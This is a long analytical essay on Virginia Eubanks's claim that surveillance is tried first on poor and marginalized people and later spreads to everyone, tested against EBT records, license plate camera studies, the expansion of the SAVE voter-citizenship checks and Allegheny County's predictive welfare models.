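# Virginia Eubanks on Surveillance of the Poor as a Preview of Surveillance for Everyone

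## The 2014 essay and the conversation behind it

Virginia Eubanks is an American political scientist and journalist who studies the technology that governments use on poor people. On 15 January 2014, the political magazine The American Prospect published her essay "Want to Predict the Future of Surveillance? Ask Poor Communities." Eubanks argued that poor people, immigrants and communities of color face new forms of surveillance early, and face the worst of them, and that everyone else meets the same systems later. She suggested that middle-class readers who wanted to know what was coming should look at the welfare office. The essay opens and closes with a remark a woman made to Eubanks at least ten years earlier in Troy, a small city in upstate New York.

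### The women at the YWCA

Eubanks came to the subject as an activist. In the 1990s she lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she built web pages for a living and worked in the community technology movement, which set up centers where people could use computers and the early internet. She moved to Troy in 1997. She spent fifteen years as a welfare rights organizer, she said in *A Conversation with Virginia Eubanks*, a 2019 podcast interview that the University of Virginia's UVA Data Points released in 2023.

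Much of her writing grew out of a project with about 90 poor and working-class women who lived at the YWCA (Young Women's Christian Association) in Troy. The project ran for four years as participatory action research, in which the researcher works with a community and shares control over the questions. Eubanks said in March 2015 on inSocialWork's *Casework, Social Justice, and the Information Age*, a podcast for social workers, that rooms at the YWCA cost $250 a month and around 80 percent of the residents had help with the rent.

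The women used that control to challenge Eubanks's questions. She had arrived believing that the main injustice in technology was the "digital divide": poor people lacked computers and were falling behind. After a year or two (her accounts differ), some of the women sat her down and told her that her questions were dumb and had nothing to do with their lives. They already ran into technology constantly, in low-wage jobs, in the criminal justice system and at the welfare office, and they were telling her to ask who it was being used on.

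### Dorothy and her card

One of the women who helped Eubanks design a computer lab at the YWCA was a young mother on welfare, whom Eubanks calls by the pseudonym Dorothy. One day the two were talking about Electronic Benefit Transfer (EBT) cards, which were then new. The cards replaced paper food stamps and work like debit cards. The state loads them with food benefits, and with cash assistance for those who get it, and holders use them to pay at the checkout.

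In the essay, Dorothy says of the cards, "They're great. Except [Social Services] uses them as a tracking device." She explains that her caseworker routinely looks at her purchase records. She tells Eubanks that poor women are the test subjects for surveillance technology, and that Eubanks should pay attention because people like her are next.

Eubanks has told the story at least three more times, and the tellings differ slightly. It appears in the introduction to her book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which the Milwaukee Independent ran as an excerpt. She also told it in *The High-Tech Poorhouse* (2018), an interview by Sam Adler-Bell, and in the 2019 podcast.

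| Telling | When the conversation took place | What the caseworker could see | The warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American Prospect, January 2014 | "A decade ago", so about 2004 | Her EBT purchase records | "You're next" |
| Book introduction in the Milwaukee Independent, 2018 | "Early 2000" | Her purchase records | "You're next" |
| Interview with Adler-Bell, January 2018 | No date | "All of my purchases" | "They're coming for you next" |
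| UVA Data Points, 2019 | "Back in 2000" | Every place where she had spent money | "They're coming for you next" |

Federal documents largely answer whether the caseworker saw what Dorothy bought or only where she bought it. In *Feasibility Study of Capturing Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Purchases*, Katz, Garasky and colleagues (2016) examined whether the US Department of Agriculture could start collecting itemized data on what people buy with SNAP benefits, the current name for food stamps. The department wanted the study because it had no such data. For every EBT purchase, its database held identifiers for the store and the household, the card number, the date, time and type of transaction, and the total amount.

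*Benefit Redemption Patterns in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Castner, Shiferaw and colleagues, 2025) lists a few more fields, such as the balance on the card before the purchase and whether the system approved or denied the payment. The store's number also matches a second file with the store's name, category and map coordinates. An analyst could therefore learn that a household spent $23 at a particular corner store on a Tuesday evening, but not whether it bought milk or soda.

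"Purchase records" is a fair name for data like that, but people mistakenly take it to mean a list of the items bought. In the 2015 podcast, for example, Eubanks's interviewer, Kathleen Kost, imagined caseworkers checking whether a family had bought chips.

Eubanks's 2019 account fits the official record best. In it, the caseworker asks Dorothy why she spends all her grocery money at the corner store when a supermarket would be cheaper, a question that requires only store names and totals. But Eubanks gave this account longest after the event, so its extra detail calls for some caution. Both federal reports also describe a national database from years later. Contractors compile the transactions state by state before the federal government gets them, so a local caseworker could plausibly call them up, but neither report establishes what appeared on a screen in Troy around 2000.

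New York State began switching to EBT in New York City in March 1999 and finished statewide in February 2001, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Benefits Transfer System State of New York*. Early 2000 is therefore a possible date if Troy had switched by then, and "a decade ago" was probably loose rounding. The exact date doesn't affect the argument, but the discrepancy is a reminder that the conversation is retold from memory.

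Dorothy was in a good position to know that her caseworker questioned her about her spending, and how that felt. Her account also gave Eubanks something to investigate that she had missed because of the talk of a digital divide. But one woman's account cannot establish how many caseworkers did this, or whether anyone designed the cards for the purpose. Her claim about what would happen to other people later was a forecast.

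Firmer evidence shows that officials have used EBT data against recipients. In 2014 the administration of Maine's governor, Paul LePage, searched the records of cash benefits and published a list of 3,650 withdrawals from ATMs in smoke shops, in liquor stores and out of state. Eubanks recounts the episode in the introduction to *Automating Inequality*. She says the list made up 0.03 percent of 1.1 million withdrawals, but 3,650 is about 0.3 percent of that total, which is still tiny. The data showed where people withdrew cash, not what they bought with it, but LePage used them to suggest that families were buying liquor, lottery tickets and cigarettes with public money.

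### The essay and its occasion

Eubanks published the essay seven months after Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, began leaking the agency's secret files. The leaks showed that the NSA was collecting phone and internet data on an enormous scale, and many Americans reacted with disbelief. Eubanks wrote that she wasn't surprised. Dorothy had described something similar years before, and Eubanks called what scandalized the middle class "old news to millions of low-income Americans, immigrants, and communities of color."

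She was also annoyed. The essay came out of frustration with a public conversation that kept returning to the worries of professional, middle-class people, she told inSocialWork. Nobody she worked with would have found the leaks revolutionary, because they took it for granted that the government watched them. It was, she added, her first big piece for a general audience, and she had a lot saved up to say. The result covers drones, stun cuffs, online dating and undersea cables in a few pages. She organized it as four lessons, under these titles:

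1. "Surveillance is a civil rights issue": agencies target groups more than individuals, so Americans should challenge mass surveillance under the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises equal protection, as well as under the Fourth, which limits searches.
2. "To a hammer, everything looks like a nail": designers test the most sweeping tools in "low rights environments", settings such as welfare programs and military operations where people expect little accountability, and police who later adopt those tools get equipment built for use on enemies.
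3. "Everyone resists surveillance, not just the bad guys": people dodge it because it is a form of power over them, though someone who needs food stamps can't simply opt out.
4. "Privacy is not the problem": many poor people have never had much privacy to lose, so Eubanks would build a defense on digital human rights instead.

### Two claims in one warning

Dorothy's warning combines two claims that need different evidence. One, the first-target claim, is that governments and companies use new surveillance systems early, and most heavily, on poor and marginalized people. Testing it means comparing groups at the same time. Eubanks does this when she describes police scanning day laborers' fingerprints on the street in Los Angeles and asks readers to imagine the outcry if police did the same to white, middle-class Americans.

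The other claim, the spread claim, is that systems that start with those people eventually reach everyone. Testing it means following a particular system for years to see whether it spreads. Either claim could be true without the other; a state might, for example, track benefit cards for half a century without ever looking at anybody's bank card.

Eubanks ended the essay by claiming, without qualification or a date, that systems tested in low rights environments will "eventually be used on everyone." The word "eventually" makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that a system still confined to welfare offices hasn't spread yet. Earlier in the essay she was more careful, writing that "many" technologies go from the military to marginal communities in the United States, and that watching those communities lets people "intuit the shape of surveillance-to-come". That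 is a claim about a useful place to look, and unlike the last sentence, it can survive a good number of counterexamples. When Michigan Radio's *Technology & Opportunity* reported on the essay in March 2014, it used the milder claim that poor communities are "often" the test spaces.

The Snowden files don't show that surveillance of the poor led to surveillance of everyone, either. They showed the government watching the general public, as welfare recipients had long assumed it was watching them. But Eubanks did not trace any NSA program back to a welfare office or show that the agency had tried one out on poor people first, so surveillance of the poor could have come earlier without leading to surveillance of everyone.

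### Before and after the essay

The argument began in Eubanks's first book, *Digital Dead End* (2011), which came out of the YWCA research. Eubanks told Adler-Bell that Dorothy appears there as "Dorothy Allen", and one chapter covers how the women encountered the state through technology at the social services office. Eubanks has described the book's second half, on the lab and workshops she and the women built together, as the hopeful one. She says she was cautiously optimistic about technology for her first ten years in the field. The recession that began in 2007 changed her mind, because automated systems were spreading through public services just as those services were losing political support.

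In 2014 Eubanks started the research for *Automating Inequality*, which took her to Indiana, Los Angeles and Pittsburgh and included 105 interviews. The book opens with her own household. In October 2015 four men beat up her partner, Jason, near their home in Troy. Days after the surgery that rebuilt his face, she found that their new health insurer had no start date on file for their coverage and had refused more than $62,000 in claims. She suspected that a fraud-detection algorithm had flagged them, but admits she will never know. Her employer's human resources office got the coverage restored within days, but correcting the bills took a year.

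The story is weak evidence that surveillance spreads from the poor to everyone else, and Eubanks doesn't present it as proof. Even if an algorithm was to blame, nothing suggests that the insurer had tried it on poor people first. She uses the episode to contrast her situation with that of many poor families, who face such scrutiny every day without the savings, flexible hours and helpful employer that she had.

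A few pages later she retells Dorothy's story and calls her insight "prescient", because the "kind of invasive electronic scrutiny she described" is now common across the class spectrum. This is a weaker claim than the one that closes the 2014 essay, since it requires only that middle-class people face similar scrutiny, not that the systems themselves reach everyone. By 2019 Eubanks had moved a little further from the essay's claim. She told UVA Data Points that the conversation with Dorothy had set her to work in earnest because she was struck by how much people's experience of the same technology depends on their power and privilege, not because she wanted to warn the middle class. This explanation relies on the claim that poor people are targeted first, and much less on the claim that everyone else will be next.

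Eubanks was still making the warning in 2021. The press list on her website includes an interview from that year in the Spanish outlet El Salto, whose headline has her comparing poor and working families to canaries in a mine. The list has nothing on the surveillance argument from 2025 or 2026. Her most recent book, *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving* (August 2026), is a memoir about caring for a partner with post-traumatic stress disorder. Her biography also lists a forthcoming collection of oral histories closer to the old subject, *Not a Number: Global Stories from the Automated Welfare State*, edited with Andrea Quijada.

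## Why new surveillance reaches poor people first

Eubanks says new surveillance reaches poor people first because designers test new tools in low rights environments. Her 2014 essay in The American Prospect lists four kinds: poor communities, repressive social programs, dictatorial regimes, and military and intelligence operations. In all of them, she writes, there are "low expectations of political accountability and transparency". People watched by a county welfare office, like people watched by an army at war, have trouble finding out what a system does and have little power over whoever runs it.

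### Why officials can experiment there

Eubanks attributes this partly to stereotypes. She writes that Americans have long seen poor women, especially women of color, as suspicious, fraudulent and wasteful, and that this makes them seem like fit targets for programs that track their spending and social lives. A politician who wants to inspect the grocery purchases of food-stamp recipients can call it fraud prevention. Homeowners who deduct mortgage interest also get a public subsidy, but a proposal to inspect their receipts would need much more explanation.

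She also argues that governments collect biometric data, such as fingerprints, from immigrants more than from native-born people because immigrants have less political power to resist. Her example is the fingerprinting of day laborers in Los Angeles, which she credits to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She doesn't say when it happened or how many people were fingerprinted, and her comparison with middle-class people is hypothetical.

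Many middle-class Americans give their fingerprints too, teachers and stockbrokers for background checks and frequent flyers to get through the airport faster. But they have applied for something and know what the prints are for, while a man waiting on a corner for work is dealing with a police officer. The example therefore shows more about the terms on which people hand over biometric data than about who hands it over.

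Finally, officials have little to fear from a failed trial because, by her definition, they answer to nobody. Her later research includes an example. In 2006 Indiana set out to automate applications for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and moved about 1,500 local caseworkers to regional call centers. Over three years the state denied more than a million applications, 54 percent more than in the previous three years, Eubanks told UVA Data Points. Omega Young lost her Medicaid for "failing to cooperate" after she missed a telephone appointment because she was in the hospital with terminal cancer. She died in March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day.

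Indiana's system was built to decide who got benefits, not to spy on anyone, so it is evidence about accountability more than about surveillance. A bank that turned people away like this would have lost them to a competitor, but Indiana's applicants had nowhere else to apply. Even so, the governor canceled the main contract, with IBM, in late 2009, and failures elsewhere have been expensive for governments. In a court brief against license plate cameras, NYU Law (2026) and the Innocence Project describe Colorado police who ordered a family out of their car at gunpoint and handcuffed them, including children. The camera alert that prompted the stop was for a motorcycle with plates from another state. The family reached a $1.9 million settlement.

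### Consent at the welfare office

Eubanks's best example of surveillance that poor people can't refuse is the statement applicants for public assistance must sign, which lets social services share their Social Security number, criminal history, and financial, medical and family information with other agencies and private companies. Applicants can decline, but then they get no food stamps, cash assistance, childcare, transportation vouchers or emergency housing, and can't even talk to a caseworker about what else is available.

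In 2019 Eubanks called such decisions "officially voluntary, but not really consensual", and described what refusing can lead to. A parent who withholds a Social Security number gets no food stamps. Without them the family may not have enough to eat, and hungry children can lead to a child protective investigation, which can end with a child in foster care.

The agency can't confirm that applicants are poor without seeing their income. Better-off people face compulsory questions as well, since everyone with enough income must file a tax return and a mortgage lender will want bank statements. This is a fair defense of the questions about income, but it does less to justify passing medical and family information to private companies. The comparison with mortgages is also weaker because a borrower who dislikes one lender's questions can try another.

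### The federal demand for food-stamp records

Once an applicant has signed, other people decide where the information goes. CALÓ News reported that in 2025 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) demanded states' records on SNAP recipients going back to 2020, including names, Social Security numbers, home addresses and immigration statuses. People had given these details to a state agency to get help buying food, and they had no say in the new use.

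On July 28, 2025, a group of states sued over the USDA's demand for SNAP data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *SNAP Data Demand*. On October 15, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the USDA from withholding SNAP funds from those states for refusing to supply the data. The department sent new demand letters on November 24 and December 23, and the states went back to court (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). *Trump administration cannot force states to supply food stamp data* (Raymond, 2026) reports that on February 26, 2026, Chesney again barred the department from cutting off the money, in an order covering 22 states.

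The federal government has also sued for the data directly, in Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. In August 2026 the California court declined to block those suits, because federal law requires the government to bring them where each state agency is located, according to Mealey's *States, D.C. Can't Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (2026). By mid-October a Michigan judge had paused the Michigan suit until the California court rules on the legal question the cases share, according to Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*. So in the fall of 2026 the states with injunctions could keep their records without losing SNAP money, but no court had finally decided whether the USDA is entitled to them. The ruling will come too late for recipients in Nevada, one of the plaintiffs, which had already handed over its data, according to the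 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture*.

The USDA put the states in much the same position as Eubanks's applicant, who must hand over the data or lose the food money. Unlike the applicant, the states had attorneys general, and they won two injunctions. This counts somewhat against the idea that nobody in such places can hold officials to account. But the states' loss of funds was the harm that persuaded the court, so recipients have been protected so far largely because their governments wanted to keep the money.

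### Targeting by group

Eubanks argues that agencies target groups more than individuals. As evidence, she cites the NSA's search for a "pattern of life", in which analysts start from a target and look at the people connected to it. Americans tend to live, study and work among people of their own race and class, and their online contacts reflect this. A search that doesn't use race can therefore still sort people by race.

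Suppose a third of a city's residents are Black, and police flag everyone who regularly phones a certain suspect. If the suspect is Black and so are four fifths of his regular callers, then four fifths of the people flagged will be Black, although the rule doesn't mention race. If the suspect is white, the same rule would probably flag mostly white people. Segregation therefore extends scrutiny from the original suspects to other people like them, but it can't by itself explain why marginalized groups get more scrutiny. Eubanks needs stereotypes and unequal power to explain how the original suspects were chosen.

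Neutral systems can also have unequal effects even when they don't search social networks. Chicago has red-light and speed cameras at nearly 300 locations, spread roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighborhoods. Yet Black and Latino motorists get a disproportionate share of the tickets, according to The Wire's *Traffic Cameras in Chicago Disproportionately Ticket Black and Latino Motorists*.

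### From the poorhouse to the welfare computer

In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks argues that long before computers, poor Americans had few rights against the people who helped them. She calls the data systems that now manage poor people the "digital poorhouse", after the institutions that counties built in large numbers from the 1820s. Poorhouses took in people who asked for public help, and kept conditions harsh enough to deter others from asking. In her account, people who entered often had to give up the right to vote or marry, and many lost their children. Medical schools needed bodies for dissection, and poorhouses gave them the corpses of inmates, who were too poor to object.

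Later in the nineteenth century, reformers in the "scientific charity" movement thought charities should investigate poor people before deciding whether to help them. Their caseworkers visited families, asked about their habits and kept files on them to separate the deserving poor from the undeserving. Eubanks sees these files as forerunners of the welfare database.

States began using computers to check welfare eligibility and look for fraud around 1970, just after the welfare rights movement had won a series of victories. The Supreme Court had stopped states from cutting off children because their mother had a man in the house (1968), from imposing a year's wait on new residents (1969), and from ending a family's benefits without a hearing (1970). More people could claim benefits, and more did. Eubanks reads the computer systems as a backlash in which officials who could no longer openly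 turn people away found a technical way to do it. This is also why she told UVA Data Points that such systems crack down on poor and working people "because we're powerful, and scary, and we have the numbers". That is compatible with her point about powerlessness, because a single applicant has almost no leverage even though welfare recipients acting together had just changed the law.

The timing fits Eubanks's explanation, but it also fits a more ordinary one, that officials had far more cases to process and bought the same machines as other large offices. Eubanks notes that nearly half of people below the poverty line received the main cash benefit in 1973, and only about 30 percent did a decade later. But Congress also tightened the rules in 1981, so computers can't account for the whole decline.

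### Counting the cameras

It is hard to measure who is under surveillance today, partly because police often don't tell the public what equipment they use. In a Virginia state survey, 55 of 159 agencies said they had done nothing to inform the public about their license plate readers (Ussin, 2026, *Norfolk State’s campus is encircled by license plate readers*). These cameras photograph every passing car and store the images in a database that police can search, typically without a warrant.

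In November 2025 a federal judge unsealed the locations of 614 cameras from the company Flock Safety in Hampton Roads, a coastal region of Virginia with 1.8 million people. In *Surveillance Inequality*, Keener, Finn and Baird (2026) mapped the cameras against the racial makeup and poverty rates of the surrounding census tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents each.

High-poverty areas had more than twice as many cameras as low-poverty areas, according to WHRO's *Flock cameras in Hampton Roads surveil Black communities more intensely* (2026). The racial gap was wider. Majority-Black tracts had four times as many cameras as majority-white ones, and the ratio was almost eight when the researchers compared tracts that were 70 percent Black with tracts that were 70 percent white. It also varied a lot between cities, as the study's figures in NYU Law's brief and in Ludwig (2026),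 in *In Virginia, Racism and Redlining Are Fueling a Flock Camera Backlash*, make clear:

| Area | Majority-Black tracts with a camera | Majority-white tracts with a camera | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton Roads | About 80% | Under 40% | Ludwig |
| Norfolk | 72% | 51.5% | NYU Law |
| Virginia Beach | 50% (1 of 2) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Ludwig |

Ludwig also writes that Black residents of Virginia Beach are 7.6 times as likely as white residents to live in a tract with a camera. But 7.6 is the ratio of the two percentages in the table, so it seems to compare tracts, not people, and the city has only two majority-Black tracts. The gap in coverage is much smaller in Norfolk, where about half of the majority-white tracts have cameras too. Keener and colleagues call surveillance a "default condition" in Black and high-poverty neighborhoods and an optional or absent one in white and low-poverty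 neighborhoods. That describes Virginia Beach better than Norfolk, where neighborhoods differ more in the density of cameras. In Norfolk, 17 cameras surround Norfolk State, a historically Black university, while about five are within a few blocks of Old Dominion University.

Police say they put surveillance where the crime is. Steve Drew, the police chief in Newport News, told WHRO that he has limited money and puts cameras where violence and calls for service are highest. Keener answers that police data partly reflect where police already look, so decisions based on the data can repeat old biases. This is a strong point about drug possession, which officers mostly discover by searching people, but a weaker one about homicides, which usually come to light wherever they happen.

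The study can't settle the dispute, because its statistics describe where the cameras are and not why police put them there. Ludwig goes too far in calling race and class the "primary predictors" of their locations. But even if crime explained every camera, police would still record innocent people's movements more in poor neighborhoods than elsewhere. Eubanks would then be right about who gets watched, but her explanation, which relies on stereotypes and poor people's lack of power, would have less support.

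In Steubenville, Ohio, public housing residents are about 25 times as likely as other residents to have government-controlled cameras observing their daily lives, according to a 2023 Washington Post investigation that NYU Law cites. Public housing is for people on low incomes, so this figure comes closer to comparing income groups. But it exaggerates the gap in surveillance of all kinds, because the landlord in public housing is part of the government, and a camera in the lobby of an expensive private building wouldn't count.

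Counts that include private cameras can show a very different pattern. Dahir, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities*, used software to find cameras in Google Street View images and had people check the results. After adjusting for crime, household income and other differences, they found fewer cameras in Black neighborhoods than in comparable ones. Cameras were most common in racially diverse neighborhoods and increased most in formerly mostly non-white areas where white residents were moving in. The researchers suspect that white newcomers use them to watch their neighbors, though the images don't show who installed a camera.

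These results don't contradict the ones from Virginia, because police control the plate readers and shops control their own security cameras. But they count against any general claim that Black neighborhoods have the most cameras. They have little bearing on poverty, because adjusting for household income removes the difference that a test of Eubanks's claim would need to measure.

### Watched more or watched first

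None of these camera counts shows who was watched first. They either compare places at one time or, in Dahir and colleagues' analysis of neighborhood change, track the growth in cameras without examining which income group had them earliest. Eubanks's essay also mixes being watched first with being watched heavily. She describes marginalized people as "both on the cutting edge of surveillance, and stuck in its backwaters", and her example of the backwaters is stop-and-frisk, the New York police practice of stopping and searching people on the street, which is heavy surveillance but not new.

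Where the order of events is known, it sometimes contradicts Eubanks. Flock first sold its license plate readers to homeowners' associations, according to Infegy, a company that analyzes social media. These associations typically represent people who own their homes, so Flock's early customers did not live in a low rights environment. But they had chosen the cameras and could use them to watch outsiders. An ACLU paper on Flock explains that private owners can make their own "hot lists" of license plates that set off an alarm. Police were also using plate readers years before Flock existed. In 2009, San Francisco police held a driver, Denise Green, at gunpoint because a reader on a patrol car had mistaken a 3 for a 7.

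Older technologies raise the same problem. The Internal Revenue Service began moving taxpayers' files onto computers in the early 1960s, before the welfare computers that Eubanks describes. Banks and card companies had records of middle-class customers' purchases well before Dorothy got her EBT card. Her case was unusual because the person looking at the records also had a say over her benefits.

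With installation dates for all 614 cameras in Hampton Roads, researchers could properly test whether the poorest tracts got theirs before the richest or only ended up with more. Norfolk State, for example, signed its contract with Flock in October 2023 and had cameras by around the spring of 2024.

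## How surveillance systems spread, and when they do not

Installation dates can show who got a system first. To show that it then spread, a researcher has to follow it for longer and establish three things:

1. A government or company used the system first on poor or marginalized people.
2. The same equipment, data or legal power then went into wider use, and not just a similar idea.
3. The general public came under it afterwards.

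A fair reading of Eubanks's "everyone", which can't be literal, is that middle-class people encounter the system in ordinary life, when they vote or go to work, without having done anything to attract attention. Something must also carry over from the surveillance of poor people. This requirement is the hardest to meet, but without it any two similar technologies would count. For example, a housing authority and a luxury hotel may both put cameras in their lobbies without either having learned from the other.

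A system could pass this test mainly through function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes or people beyond its original ones. The first use puts the software, the staff and often the legislation in place, so the next use costs little. It may also be easier politically. If a system starts in a low rights environment, few people with influence object when it is built, and by the time it affects them it looks like an established part of government.

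### The acoustic device

In her American Prospect essay, Eubanks's main and most detailed example of technology moving from the military to marginal communities at home is the Long Range Acoustic Device (LRAD), a loudspeaker that can send painful sound over long distances. She writes that American Technology Corporation, a San Diego military contractor, developed it in response to the 2000 bombing of the warship USS Cole in Yemen, and that police then used it to disperse protesters at the 2009 G20 summit in Pittsburgh.

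The equipment clearly moved from the military to the police, but the case meets the rest of the test less well. Protesters at an international summit are a mixed crowd, and one of the people hurt in Pittsburgh was Karen Piper, an English professor who had gone to observe. The city later paid her $72,000 to settle a lawsuit. The device hasn't reached the general public, since most Americans have never had one pointed at them. It also collects no information, so it isn't really surveillance. The case supports the narrower claim that weapons built for war end up with the police.

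### From benefit checks to voter rolls

The essay doesn't mention a much better case, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE), a federal service for checking people's immigration status. Congress ordered it in 1986, and it dates from 1987, according to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026). When an immigrant applied for unemployment insurance or health coverage, for example, the benefits office could enter the applicant's immigration number and get an answer from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) or its predecessor.

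The American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) explains that SAVE searches other databases and is not itself a database of citizenship. That made it easy to extend, because connecting one more set of records could bring in millions of people without asking them for anything.

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered DHS to help election officials check voters' citizenship, and ordered the Social Security Administration to open its records for the purpose. The changes that followed, as Friedman and Orey and the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describe them, were large:

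| | Before 2025 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| What an office needed | An immigration number from DHS | A full or partial Social Security number would do |
| Main records searched | DHS immigration files | Those files plus Social Security records |
| People covered | Immigrants, including naturalized citizens | US-born citizens too |
| Size of a search | One person | Thousands of people |
| Price for states and counties | A fee for each search | Free |

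Election officials could use SAVE before 2025, and ProPublica reported that ten states had agreements to do so. They rarely used it, and most voters stayed out of the system, because looking voters up was inconvenient without an immigration number, which people don't give when they register to vote.

Now an election office can upload its whole voter roll. DHS sends the details to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether they match its files and whether those files list each person as a citizen. If the office has only part of someone's Social Security number and Social Security finds a match, DHS receives the full number for its own records. SAVE also keeps the uploaded voter data and the results, ProPublica found, and the agreement between the two agencies doesn't bar DHS from using the Social Security data for other purposes, such as immigration enforcement.

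By October 2025, state voting agencies had submitted more than 46 million voter queries. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the government later put the total at more than 65 million voters in 26 states, and that SAVE had flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens.

SAVE therefore began by checking a marginalized group and went on to check a large part of the general public. The same agency runs the same service, partly on the same legal basis. The Supreme Court has relied on a provision of a 1996 immigration law to conclude that DHS is probably allowed to obtain citizenship information from other agencies.

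But the records that brought US-born citizens into SAVE came from Social Security. The government created Social Security numbers in 1936 to track the earnings of workers in commerce and industry. The program at first left out farm and domestic workers, many of them Black, and Congress made the number a condition of cash welfare only in the 1970s. In this famous example of function creep, the number's use spread from regular wage earners to the poor. The new SAVE joins Social Security records to a system that started with immigrants, and it could not have covered everyone without those records.

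It also took nearly forty years and a presidential order. Anyone applying the test in 2024 would have listed SAVE as a system that had hardly spread beyond its original use.

### Whom the new system gets wrong

DHS tested its rebuilt version of SAVE and deployed it to users in two weeks, DHS official David Jennings said on a call described in a joint investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration often doesn't learn that they have naturalized, so SAVE reports them as possible noncitizens.

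In Boone County, Missouri, a citizenship check flagged 74 voters, and more than half turned out to be citizens. One had registered at his own naturalization ceremony, with help from the county clerk's staff. Missouri officials had told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results. After a revision in January 2026, the list of flagged voters in St. Louis County fell from 691 people to 133.

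Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 of them as potential noncitizens. In the 97 counties that supplied data to the two newsrooms, more than 5 percent of the flagged voters proved to be citizens. The real share is probably higher, because a citizen who misses the letter or the deadline looks the same as a noncitizen who doesn't reply.

A Bipartisan Policy Center study of four jurisdictions, released in December 2026, found a higher rate. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5* (News From The States, 2026) reports that 22 percent of the people SAVE flagged were citizens. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, describes the result as one in five American voters misidentified, but the figure covers only the people SAVE flagged. The study judged SAVE a poor final arbiter of citizenship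 but a useful initial screen.

Even with a very accurate system, many of the flags here would be false, because so few noncitizens register. Utah checked more than 2 million voter records in 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones. If a system flagged all 52 but also wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 citizens, it would add about 20 citizens to the list, more than a quarter of the total. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far an official can trust a flag. According to The Washington Times (2026), DHS reported 98 percent accuracy for its employees' manual checks in 2025, one percentage point lower than in 2024.

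Stephen Richer of the libertarian Cato Institute expects the revived system to have little effect on elections and thinks it may slightly improve the voter rolls (Richer 2026, *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*). The small number of flags supports his view on elections. But the claim that surveillance spreads is about who gets checked, and the old SAVE would never have searched for most of those 65 million voters.

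The system began with immigrants and now covers nearly everyone, but its mistakes still fall mostly on naturalized citizens. A voter born in Ohio will usually pass without knowing that the search took place. Sofia Minotti, a Texas voter who was born in Argentina and became a citizen years ago, had to prove her citizenship to stay on the rolls. DHS also refers flagged voters for possible criminal investigation.

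### The fight over SAVE in court

The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and others sued in September 2025 under the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. In June 2026 a federal judge in Washington, Sparkle Sooknanan, ruled for them and struck down the 2025 changes.

DHS switched off the new features, but in July a federal judge in Florida ordered it to keep an earlier promise to run large-scale searches for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which it had made to settle their lawsuit. For a time DHS was under two contradictory court orders, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS, USCIS, DOGE Overhaul Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements Database*.

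An appeals court refused to suspend Sooknanan's ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it on September 25, with three justices dissenting. The majority in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) found that the challengers would probably lose. The expanded SAVE can therefore operate during the appeal, though no court has finally settled whether it is lawful. On October 9 Sooknanan struck down a separate Justice Department policy of collecting states' unredacted voter lists and checking them through SAVE.

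The government already wants to use SAVE for more purposes. A 2026 executive order requires DHS to compile a list of the adult citizens in every state, and in August the Supreme Court lifted an injunction that had blocked it in the states that sued (*Trump v. California*, 2026). NPR reports that the September decision lets the administration use SAVE for these lists. The federal housing department has also proposed using the expanded SAVE to verify eligibility for its programs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) objects that the proposal ignores the system's known errors. If the proposal is adopted, people who need help with housing will be checked with a more powerful version of a tool first used on benefit applicants.

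### Newborns and office workers

Eubanks did predict an expansion of a system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since 2016, when someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, software has searched county records and scored the family's risk from 1 to 20. Staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate. In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks wrote that a quarter of the software's variables measured use of programs for poor people. She also worried that the county might one day rate every family.

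In 2020 the county started Hello Baby, which offers support to the parents of newborns and uses a predictive model to decide which of them to offer the most help. The model scores families from all classes unless they opt out, whether or not anyone has reported them. This comes fairly close to what Eubanks feared, and the county carried its linked records over from the earlier program.

The model itself is new, however, and the county says it doesn't use the scores in child-abuse investigations. Better-off families get scores too, but the county's records contain much less about parents who pay for private doctors and have never needed a shelter or been in jail. The program has also not spread beyond the parents of new babies.

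Workplace tracking seems at first to be another case that supports Eubanks's prediction. Warehouse companies timed workers between scans, and employers later measured professionals in similar ways. Jodi Kantor and Arya Sundaram reported in the New York Times in 2022 that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked the productivity of individual workers, and that the practice was spreading to jobs that require graduate degrees, including hospice chaplaincy.

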